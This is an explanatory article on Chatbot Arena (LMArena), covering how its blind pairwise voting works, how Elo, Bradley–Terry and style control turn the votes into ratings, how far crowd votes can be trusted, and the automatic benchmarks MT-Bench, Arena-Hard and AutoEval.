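# Chatbot Arena and LMArena: method, history and growth

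## How the voting site works and how it began

Chatbot Arena is a public website for comparing large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two models without knowing which produced each one, and votes for the better answer. The operators use the votes to rate each model and publish a ranking, or leaderboard, which AI developers and journalists cite widely. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened the site on 24 April 2023. The project became a company called LMArena in April 2025, and the site has been called Arena since 28 January 2026.

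### Why the founders asked for comparisons

Most benchmarks (tests of language models) work like a school exam. Every model gets the same questions, and a program checks its replies against the right answers. This is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it fails for much of what people ask a chatbot. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the site, includes a request for things to do with a girlfriend in Lille. Two models each gave fifteen reasonable suggestions, and no answer key can determine which list is better. Fixed questions that are put online can also end up in the text that a new model learns from, so a high score may reflect memory.

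The founders had faced the grading problem a month before the launch. On 30 March 2023 they released Vicuna-13B, a chatbot made by training Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The training cost around $300. To evaluate it, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. In the announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics.

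The alternative was to ask people, but one person's seven out of ten is another's nine. Chiang and colleagues thought it unlikely that a large crowd could be held to one scoring standard, which people don't need when they only have to choose the better of two answers. The launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), added some practical requirements. The system had to handle too many models to compare every pair, place a new model after relatively few votes, and rank all the models in a single order. The team adopted the Elo rating system from chess, which has the same needs.

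Later evidence supports the choice to collect comparisons rather than scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The site's "both are bad" button works rather like a score, because the voter judges both answers against a private standard. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when votes were few. People became harder to please but kept preferring the same models. If the site had collected scores out of ten, a model that arrived in 2024 would probably have looked worse than an equally good one from 2023.

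### The first ranking

LMSYS began as a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Vicuna was one of many chatbots that researchers built in the spring of 2023 on openly available models, and new ones appeared every week. The site offered nine of these chatbots for comparison and collected about 4,700 valid votes between 24 April and 1 May.

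Vicuna came first with a rating of 1169, ahead of Berkeley's Koala (1082) and Open Assistant's model (1065). Meta's plain LLaMA was eighth with 932, and a model from Stability AI was last with 858. On this scale a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so Vicuna, with a 311-point lead over the last-placed model, should win about six in seven battles against it.

The ranking was limited, as it left out the leading commercial models and paired the others unevenly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had joined the site by the time Zheng and colleagues published the table on 3 May. The pairings were uneven because the team at first matched models by expected strength and only later drew them at random. The organisers' own model came first, though loyalty is an unlikely reason because the models' names were hidden. The site still grew quickly. By July, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation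 Dataset Release*, it had about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses on 22 models.

### One battle, step by step

A comparison on the site is called a battle. The visitor first accepts terms of use that allow the operators to release the conversation, then types a prompt of their choice, such as a riddle, a broken piece of code or a request for a poem. The software picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. Chiang and colleagues gave more battles to pairs of models with similar strength, because their order is most in doubt.

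A visitor who can't choose between the first answers can continue the conversation with both models at once. The visitor then votes with one of four buttons, which name Model A as the winner, name Model B, call the battle a tie, or reject both answers as bad. LMSYS added the fourth button on 29 April 2023, five days after the launch. In the 1.8 million battles that Chen and colleagues counted up to August 2024, more than a third of votes named no winner (18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad").

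The site shows the models' names only after the user votes, and votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it, for instance by mentioning who made the model. The operators therefore search the conversations for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and drop those that contain them. This filter does not exclude votes from people who recognise a model by its style.

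The procedure has changed little. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes the same sequence, with new models drawn for the next reply after each vote. The site also lets people chat with a model of their choice or compare two they pick by name. Neither mode affects the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

### What people asked

By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on 50 models, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. An earlier public collection of human preferences from Anthropic was larger, at 339,000 conversations, but came from only 143 people. English accounted for 77% of the Arena conversations, Chinese for 5%, and each other language for less than 2%. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns.

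To see what the prompts were about, Chiang and colleagues used software to convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then group prompts with similar numbers. This produced 600 clusters. The largest, on word play and phonetics, held only 1% of the prompts. Others covered poetry, cooking, databases and medical questions.

Some subjects, however, separate models much better than others. The team took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had another model judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. The gap between two models on the leaderboard thus depends partly on what visitors ask.

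### Do the votes match expert judgement?

Chiang and colleagues also checked whether the crowd votes as careful readers would. They randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and either Llama-2-13B, a small open model, or the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged each battle without knowing which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

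The crowd agreed with an expert in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. The paper attributes the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts without a right answer. In one battle, a student pasted in a multiple-choice question about plants. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama gave the same option with two paragraphs of explanation, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. The paper attributes the remaining gap between the crowd and the experts to voters who overlooked factual errors. That explanation fits the Llama battles better than the GPT-3.5 battles, where the crowd agreed with the second expert more often (83.1%) than the first expert did (79.4%).

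These figures sound high, and the authors conclude that the votes are of "decent quality". But GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles, whoever was judging, so some agreement would be expected by chance. Two people who each picked GPT-4-Turbo 85% of the time without reading the answers would both pick it in 72% of battles and both reject it in another 2%, so they would agree about three times in four. *Cohen's Kappa*, Bland's teaching notes on medical measurement, calls percentage agreement misleading for this reason. The usual remedy is a statistic called kappa, which *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee and colleagues, 1999) traces to Cohen in 1960. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each option, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. Zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement.

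The paper's win rates are enough for the calculation if every battle had a winner. The crowd favoured GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of its battles against Llama and 76.3% of those against GPT-3.5, and the experts favoured it in 82.5% to 89.4%.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Judges | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
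| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

Chance alone would produce most of the agreement. In one row, the crowd and the expert agreed slightly less often than two people voting at random would have. With a sample this small, each rate could easily be off by five points or more, and only two of the six are clearly above chance.

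The paper does not explain how it counted ties, and the method affects chance agreement. If it left ties out, the table needs no change. If it treated a tie as a battle that GPT-4-Turbo failed to win, chance agreement falls by about four points at most. If it counted a tie as half a win, chance agreement could be much lower. For the first row, it would be about 61% if the crowd and the expert had each called a fifth of the battles a tie, and kappa would rise to about 0.3. The published win rates fit either 160 battles per pair without half wins or 80 per pair with them, so they do not show whether ties counted as half wins.

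A low kappa does not show that the voters were careless, either. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out, in a study of automated judges, that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most comparisons. A leaderboard also doesn't need voters to agree on every battle. The crowd and both experts picked the same overall winner in both match-ups, though the crowd's margin was smaller. Careless votes would have this effect if they fell evenly on all models, because they would shrink the gaps between models without changing their order.

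The order of closely matched models can change, though. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones and followed three models. Two moved five places and the third did not move. All three had appeared in few battles, which made their ranks easier to change.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) tested the crowd on the same site with many pairs of models that can read images, including evenly matched ones. The study sampled five battles from every pair, and four doctoral students labelled 516 battles. On a subset of 100, users and experts agreed 72% of the time without ties and 56% with them, while experts agreed with each other 77% and 59% of the time. Including ties therefore lowered agreement by 16 to 18 points. The 72% is more impressive than it looks, because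 no single model wins most of the battles and blind guessing should do worse here than in the GPT-4-Turbo study. Rankings from the two sets of votes also correlated strongly, at 0.87. This is stronger evidence for the crowd than the original study, although it concerns questions about images.

Even experts agree little on some questions. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. Across twenty combinations of model pair and criterion, their agreement, measured by kappa, never rose above 0.27, and in five it fell below zero, the level expected by chance. On prompts like these, a vote that looks odd may still be sincere.

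### The limits that the authors named

Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Based on languages and topics, Chou and colleagues later inferred that most users probably live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in technical fields. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, so a total of 90,000 users overstates how many people's tastes shape the ranking.

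The prompts also come almost entirely from the site's own chat window. People trying out a free chatbot write different prompts than specialists in law or medicine do, or companies that have built a model into their software. The 600 clusters describe only the first kind of use.

The votes measure how helpful an answer seems, not its safety. A model may give the better answer by declining a dangerous request and still lose the battle. The authors thought safety needed a separate evaluation alongside the votes.

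## From votes to ratings

Until December 2023 the operators used Elo, the chess system, to turn the votes into ratings. They then switched to Bradley–Terry, a statistical method that estimates every model's strength from all the votes at once. Later changes, such as the adjustment for writing style, build on Bradley–Terry.

### Elo and the order of the votes

In Elo, the gap between two ratings gives a forecast. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then

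P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the error in the forecast:

new a = a + K × (result − P(A beats B))

The result is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses. B's rating moves by the same amount as A's in the opposite direction. The constant K controls how far one game can move a rating.

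Suppose two models start at 1000, K is 32, and they play each other twice, winning one game each. The winner of the first game gains 16 points and leads 1016 to 984. The other model now has a forecast 45.4% chance of winning the second game, so it gains 17.5 points when it wins. The winner of the first game ends near 998.5 and the other near 1001.5, although their records are identical.

Recent games should count for more in chess, because players improve and decline. Most language models stay the same after release, so the order of their votes is noise. Chiang and colleagues saw considerable variation in the site's early ratings and first tried to find a better K. They then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each and averaged the results. In the two-game example, averaging the ratings from the two possible orders puts both models back at 1000.

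This made the ratings more stable, but the published confidence intervals, the ranges meant to show how uncertain each rating is, were too wide. The team calculated them from the spread of the 1,000 runs. Each run depends heavily on its last few games, so single runs vary much more than their average does. The intervals therefore reflected the uncertainty in one Elo run rather than in the average.

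### One fixed strength per model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one fixed strength, s. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the Elo curve in different units, with one unit of s worth about 174 rating points. The method of finding the strengths is what changes. For each battle, let p be the model's chance that A wins, and let y be 1 if A won and 0 if B did. A computer then searches for the set of strengths that makes this sum, the log-likelihood, as large as possible:

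sum over all battles of [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

These are the strengths under which the actual votes were most probable. The order of the votes has no effect on the sum.

Elo lets chess organisers around the world update ratings after each game, but the team had all the votes in one place and didn't need to update ratings that way. The new ratings and rankings were almost the same as those from the old averages. The confidence intervals improved, and were now visibly wider for new models with few votes.

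A model can have a fixed strength only if the model doesn't change. OpenAI had replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with a June version under the same name, so the site had been pooling votes for both. Chiang and colleagues separated them and found ratings of 1201 for March and 1152 for June, a gap at which the March version should win 57% of the time. Users may have preferred the March version, but the gap could also have arisen because the site's visitors had changed or because the March version had never faced the models that arrived after July. The team put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

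Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any forecast. The operators set the scale by fixing one model's rating. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixed Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 1114.

### What to do with ties

The basic formula doesn't cover the many votes without a winner. Chiang and colleagues counted each one as half a win and half a loss, so y is 0.5. This brings ratings closer together. If A wins 50 battles, loses 20 and ties 30, it scores 65% and leads by 108 points. Without the ties, it would score 71% and lead by 159.

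A tie between two chatbots may not be evidence that they are equally strong. Two chess players who draw have probably played about equally well, but a strong and a weak chatbot will also tie if someone asks for the capital of France. Tang, Zhang and colleagues question the chess analogy partly for this reason in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025).

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods that give ties their own probability. In one, a voter calls a tie whenever the difference between the answers falls below a threshold. In the other, ties are most likely between equally strong models and become rarer as the gap in strength grows. With a single tie setting for all models, both methods were off by more than 10% on ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary between models reduced the error about a hundredfold. Arena's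 leaderboard has still kept the half-win rule, which is simpler and needs no extra settings.

### How certain a rating is

A model that wins 64 of 100 votes against one opponent has an estimated lead of about 100 points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 71. The true lead could easily be 30 points or 170. If the model won the same share of 10,000 votes, a hundred times as many, the interval would be about a tenth as wide, at plus or minus 7.

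The calculation is harder with dozens of models, because each opponent's strength is uncertain too. One solution is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the votes, refits the ratings to each and measures how much the ratings vary. Another is a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. The usual formula assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, which is unlikely, since a language model may be good at the particular things that one rival does badly. Chiang and colleagues therefore preferred "sandwich" standard errors. Their formula puts the observed variation of the votes around the fitted forecasts between two copies of a term for how precisely the votes determine the strengths. These standard errors remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation.

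The paper used the sandwich method because it gave narrower intervals in large simulated samples. The public leaderboard, however, kept using the bootstrap until July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The replacement formula gave nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

Separately, uneven pairing can bias the ratings. Because the Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, a language model's rating can depend on which opponents it met most. In the paper's data, GPT-4-Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and the small Llama-2-7B in 106. The fit therefore divides the weight of each battle by how often that pair appeared. Each battle against Llama-2-7B would count about 29 times as much as one against Claude 2.1, so the two pairings would have equal influence overall.

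Relying heavily on a few battles makes the ratings noisier. When the company introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025, intervals widened and more models tied. Arena (2026) says in its leaderboard policy that the scores are unbiased whatever probability it assigns to each pairing. That can only be true for pairs that meet. A model retired in 2024 never faced one released in 2026, and weighting can't supply the missing battles, so their relative position depends on common opponents and the Bradley–Terry formula.

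### Choosing which models to compare

The operators also need fewer votes if they choose pairs of models well. Chiang and colleagues proposed showing each pair in proportion to how much one more battle would narrow its confidence interval. If the results are equally variable, a pair's 11th battle narrows the interval about 900 times as much as its 1,001st. The rule favours pairs with few battles and pairs that are evenly matched.

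The team tested this in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rate of every pair to a given precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes, 54% more than the adaptive rule's 4,400. For the ratings, it needed 17,200 votes, only 5% more than the adaptive rule's 16,400. The leaderboard publishes ratings, so the smaller saving is the relevant one. It is probably small because every battle also helps to rate models that weren't in it, through shared opponents. By April 2026, Arena's policy was to sample public models mostly at equal rates, with extra battles for new and leading ones.

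### From ratings to ranks

Two models whose intervals overlap may be in the wrong order. The site used to give such models shared ranks. In November 2025 Arena replaced these with a "raw rank", which is the model's position by score alone, and a "rank spread", which runs from its best plausible rank to its worst. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit.

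The sample output in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides real figures for an example. If these three models were the whole leaderboard, the ranks would be:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1071 | 1064–1079 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055–1067 | 3 | 2–3 |

Grok's interval overlaps both of the others, so it could rank anywhere among the three. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are tied, because either could be second, even though o3's interval is entirely above Gemini's. The intervals are a better guide than the rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

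In December 2025, LMArena released Arena-Rank, the software behind these calculations, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. It runs more than 30 times as fast as the earlier public code, which the company had stopped maintaining. Outsiders can use it to check the arithmetic on any votes they have, but they can't recompute the whole current leaderboard because the company publishes only part of its data.

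### Separating style from substance

By mid-2024 some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with Anthropic's much-praised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether long and heavily formatted answers were winning votes regardless of their content.

The method, called style control, adds terms to the same regression. Besides the strength of each model, the formula for a battle now includes the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists:

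log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + g1 × (length difference) + g2 × (list difference) + ...

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. The computer estimates the style coefficients (the g values) together with the strengths. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, and models that write long answers get less credit for length.

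LMSYS divided each difference between two answers by their combined total. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% between answers of 20 and 40. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation would therefore win about 56% of the time, as if its model were rated 43 points higher.

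The adjustment moved several well-known models. The ranks here include ties:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. Length is also hard to separate from quality, because working through a problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Style control can then remove credit that the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials, which could vary length separately from content.

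Style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, AI agents trained chatbots, and people compared them on a voting site modelled on Chatbot Arena. Style control cut a reference NVIDIA model's lead over the best agent-trained model from 21 points to one. Lists had a stronger effect on the study's voters, with coefficients of 0.294 and 0.222 in two rounds of voting, than on LMSYS's. LMArena found its coefficients fairly stable over time, but they evidently don't carry over to every set of models and voters. In August 2025 the company went back to plain Bradley–Terry for its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

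The same technique can correct other biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it started counting the votes from these battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left. Models also did better when the earlier replies came from the same company's models. Arena added a term to the regression for each effect.

### Adding a check on facts

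Style control doesn't detect factual errors in polished answers. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checking. The software takes a random sample of battles and extracts each claim that can be checked on the web, such as a president's age. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle", and a larger margin counts as a stronger win.

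An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A model could benefit from this rule by saying nothing useful, but it would lose the human votes, which make up 75% of the combined fit by default. If A won 60% of the human votes against B but averaged 40% on facts, the combined figure would be 55%, and A's rating lead would fall from 70 points to 35.

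Arena checked more than two million claims, and in ordinary text battles 87% were true. As Arena gave factual accuracy more weight, OpenAI and Grok models rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Human preference was only weakly related to factual accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that voters miss factual errors.

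The fact-checking has its own weaknesses. It relies on AI agents to judge what is true, although Arena calibrated their estimates against a set of verified claims. It also averages over claims, so a trivial error counts as much as a dangerous one, and an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores below an answer with a single true claim. Users have to select the factuality ranking, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains, and the default leaderboard does not include it.

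### A test of the single strength

All these ratings assume that one number per model is enough. The formula uses A's lead over B and B's lead over C to predict how often A should beat C. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that it fails for closely related models.

The results of Llama 3's large and small versions against other models, for instance, imply that the large one should win 60.3% of the battles between them, excluding ties. It won 64.7% of 7,797. To measure the pattern, the study multiplied the strength gap by a factor for each kind of relationship. The factor was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation, 1.12 for other models from the same lab and 1 for unrelated models. A factor of 1.37 turns a 55% forecast into 57%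 and a 70% forecast into 76%.

A plausible explanation is that related models share most of their habits, so a voter's opinion of those habits doesn't affect the result. The vote then depends on the few things that one model does better, while votes between unrelated models depend more on taste. The factors were also above 1 in a smaller set of votes from 2025, but they were less certain. The factors also depend on how ties are counted. Under Arena's half-win rule, the factor for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.19.

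Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard. Models moved by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the ratings. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, because the published ratings make the two look more evenly matched than they are. Bakshi and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 260 direct votes between the two would give the win rate to within three percentage points.

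## Category rankings, automatic judges and agent tests

The overall rating averages over all prompts, so the site also publishes category leaderboards, each based on the votes for one kind of prompt. Software labels prompts by language and task, and a prompt can have several labels. A German question about broken Python code, for example, counts towards both the German and the coding rankings. The operators fit the ratings separately for each category. A category with a tenth of all votes has confidence intervals about three times as wide as those on the overall leaderboard, so more of its models tie.

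The task labels include coding, mathematics and creative writing. Seven other labels describe what a prompt demands, such as specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and a prompt with most of these seven labels counts as a hard prompt. Arena also ranks models on expert prompts, and in December 2025 it recommended that ranking for telling the leading models apart. In May 2026 it analysed more than 250,000 web-development prompts and split the web-development ranking by type of task.

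### Does one ranking fit everyone?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that the overall ranking hides strong disagreements. Their data covered 52 models and 116 languages, with 89,193 votes that picked a winner and 19,375 ties. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 more to groups of votes defined by language, language family, task and combinations of these.

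Rankings for a single language or language family predicted their own votes far better than the overall ranking did, while rankings for a single task did about as poorly as the overall ranking. Grok 4 was in the overall top five but came last among the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

The study also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that someone else picked the opposite winner for the same two models. (The abstract gives "nearly two-thirds".) This is less alarming than it sounds, because that much cancelling could occur even if every group of voters had the same tastes. If one model wins 64 of 100 battles against another, as a 100-point lead predicts, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72 votes cancel out.

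The language results have a different problem. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. With so few votes, a model that happens to win its only battles gets an extreme rating, and the ranking then appears to predict those battles almost perfectly. In the Italian creative-writing group, a Llama 4 model beat a GPT-4.1 model and o3 beat an Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fitted ranking still ordered all four. Rankings from random groups of votes had much smaller gaps between models, but this supports a real effect of language only if those groups were equally small.

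The study also found five rankings that together "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote is covered if any of the five gives its winner a high enough probability. This is a weak test, because any ranking with large enough gaps, together with its exact reverse, would cover every decisive vote. The result therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups. Establishing how much language matters would require predicting new votes in languages that have thousands of them.

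The overall ranking separates the leading models poorly. Moondra and colleagues report that on 4 May 2026, only 50 points separated the first model on the site from the fiftieth. By the usual formula, a model with that lead should win about 57% of its battles against the other, though the study gives 53%.

### MT-Bench

Collecting thousands of votes takes too long for a developer who needs to compare ten trial versions of a model, so the site's founders also built automatic tests in which a model judges the answers instead of voters. They released one of these, MT-Bench, in June 2023 and described it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al.).

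MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up that depends on the first answer. The team looked at two months of prompts from the site, identified eight common types and wrote ten questions for each. The types were writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-4 graded each answer on its own, and the leaderboard showed the resulting score beside the Elo rating. Many open models did much worse on the follow-ups than on the opening questions, while the strong commercial models did not.

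GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, according to the team's summary on Arena's blog. Some of that agreement would occur by chance.

The team also described several weaknesses of model judges. A judge may favour the first answer, the longer answer or one it wrote itself, and it may misgrade answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. The remedies they studied were showing the judge sample verdicts, having it reason step by step before deciding, giving it a correct answer for reference, and training a model specially for judging. The team warned in the summary that judges still made errors, especially in mathematics, even with some of these remedies in place.

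### Arena-Hard

MT-Bench had too few questions to tell similar models apart. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced a replacement, Arena-Hard, in April 2024. Its prompts came from real users, and software selected them:

1. The team started with 200,000 prompts from the site and grouped them by meaning, as in the earlier study of topics. This produced more than 4,000 topics.
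2. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo checked the prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt got one point for each criterion that it met.
3. The team averaged the points within each topic and kept 250 topics with an average of at least six. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and vague questions about design styles scored low.
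4. They drew two prompts at random from each of these topics, 500 in all.

To check that the criteria were useful, LMSYS compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-70B on 50 prompts at each score. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score, so high-scoring prompts separated the two models more clearly.

Every model then answered the 500 prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first wrote its own answer, then chose one of five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse". It judged each pair twice, swapping the order the second time to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. A Bradley–Terry fit converted the 1,000 verdicts on each model into a win rate against the baseline. Testing one model cost about $25.

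LMSYS proposed two measures of how good such a test is. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement is the average score over the pairs that the human votes separate. A pair scores +1 if the test separates the two models in the same order as the votes, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if it doesn't separate them. If a test got eight pairs right, reversed one and didn't separate another, its agreement would be 70%.

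The comparison used 20 leading models, which form 190 pairs. It also included AlpacaEval 2.0, another test with a model judge.

| Test | Prompts per model | Separability | Agreement with human ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 26.1% | 91.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 800 | 83.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 1,000 | 87.4% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Human votes (English) | over 10,000 | 85.8% | – | – |

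MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 pairs. Its agreement was low because it left most pairs unseparated; it put almost none in the wrong order. The ordinary rank correlation of 91.3% doesn't reflect this weakness because it ignores how certain each position is. Arena-Hard separated slightly more pairs than the human votes did, but this doesn't make it more accurate. Its intervals measure how much the score depends on the choice of prompts, but not any consistent bias in the judge.

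Such biases became visible when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its own score rose from 60.4 to 71.8, and that of the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 46.8 to 63.6. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because the unrelated open model Yi-34B gained even more, from 23.1 to 46.6, and Claude still ranked a GPT-4 model above itself. LMSYS found that Claude graded more leniently and treated serious errors as minor ones. Its agreement with the human ranking was 66.7%, compared with 89.1% for GPT-4-Turbo.

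LMSYS also tested whether long answers swayed the judges. It told GPT-3.5-Turbo to explain things in detail, and the model's win rate rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and from 28% to 41% with Claude. Telling the model to be chatty also lengthened its answers but hardly changed the results. The judges may have rewarded detail rather than length.

### The choice of baseline

Version 2 of Arena-Hard has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used it in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* to test whether the choice of baseline matters. They had five model judges compare every pair of 22 models on every prompt, a total of 866,250 comparisons, and then checked how well the results against a single baseline reproduced the full ranking.

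The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the top model in the set, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge and o3 as the baseline, about 91% of model pairs came out in the same order as in the full comparison. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model from Google, as the baseline, 98% did. Arena-Hard's original baseline had ranked fourth of 36 models, which was probably too high for a good baseline.

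The same study suggests that the judge's disagreement with people is a bigger problem. The judge's ranking agreed with the site's human ranking on the order of about 66% of model pairs with the worst baseline and only 79% with the best. Version 2 of the test, with 750 prompts, is also too small to separate closely matched models. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the baseline differ, confirming that lead would take about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts in total, depending on the baseline.

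MT-Bench and the original Arena-Hard are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use Arena-Hard version 2 to study model judges. Arena has described Arena-Hard as a static test that is not representative of the live site.

### AutoEval

For new models, the leaderboard now uses AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026. AutoEval relies on a reward model, a program that scores any answer to a prompt with a single number. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past votes to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.

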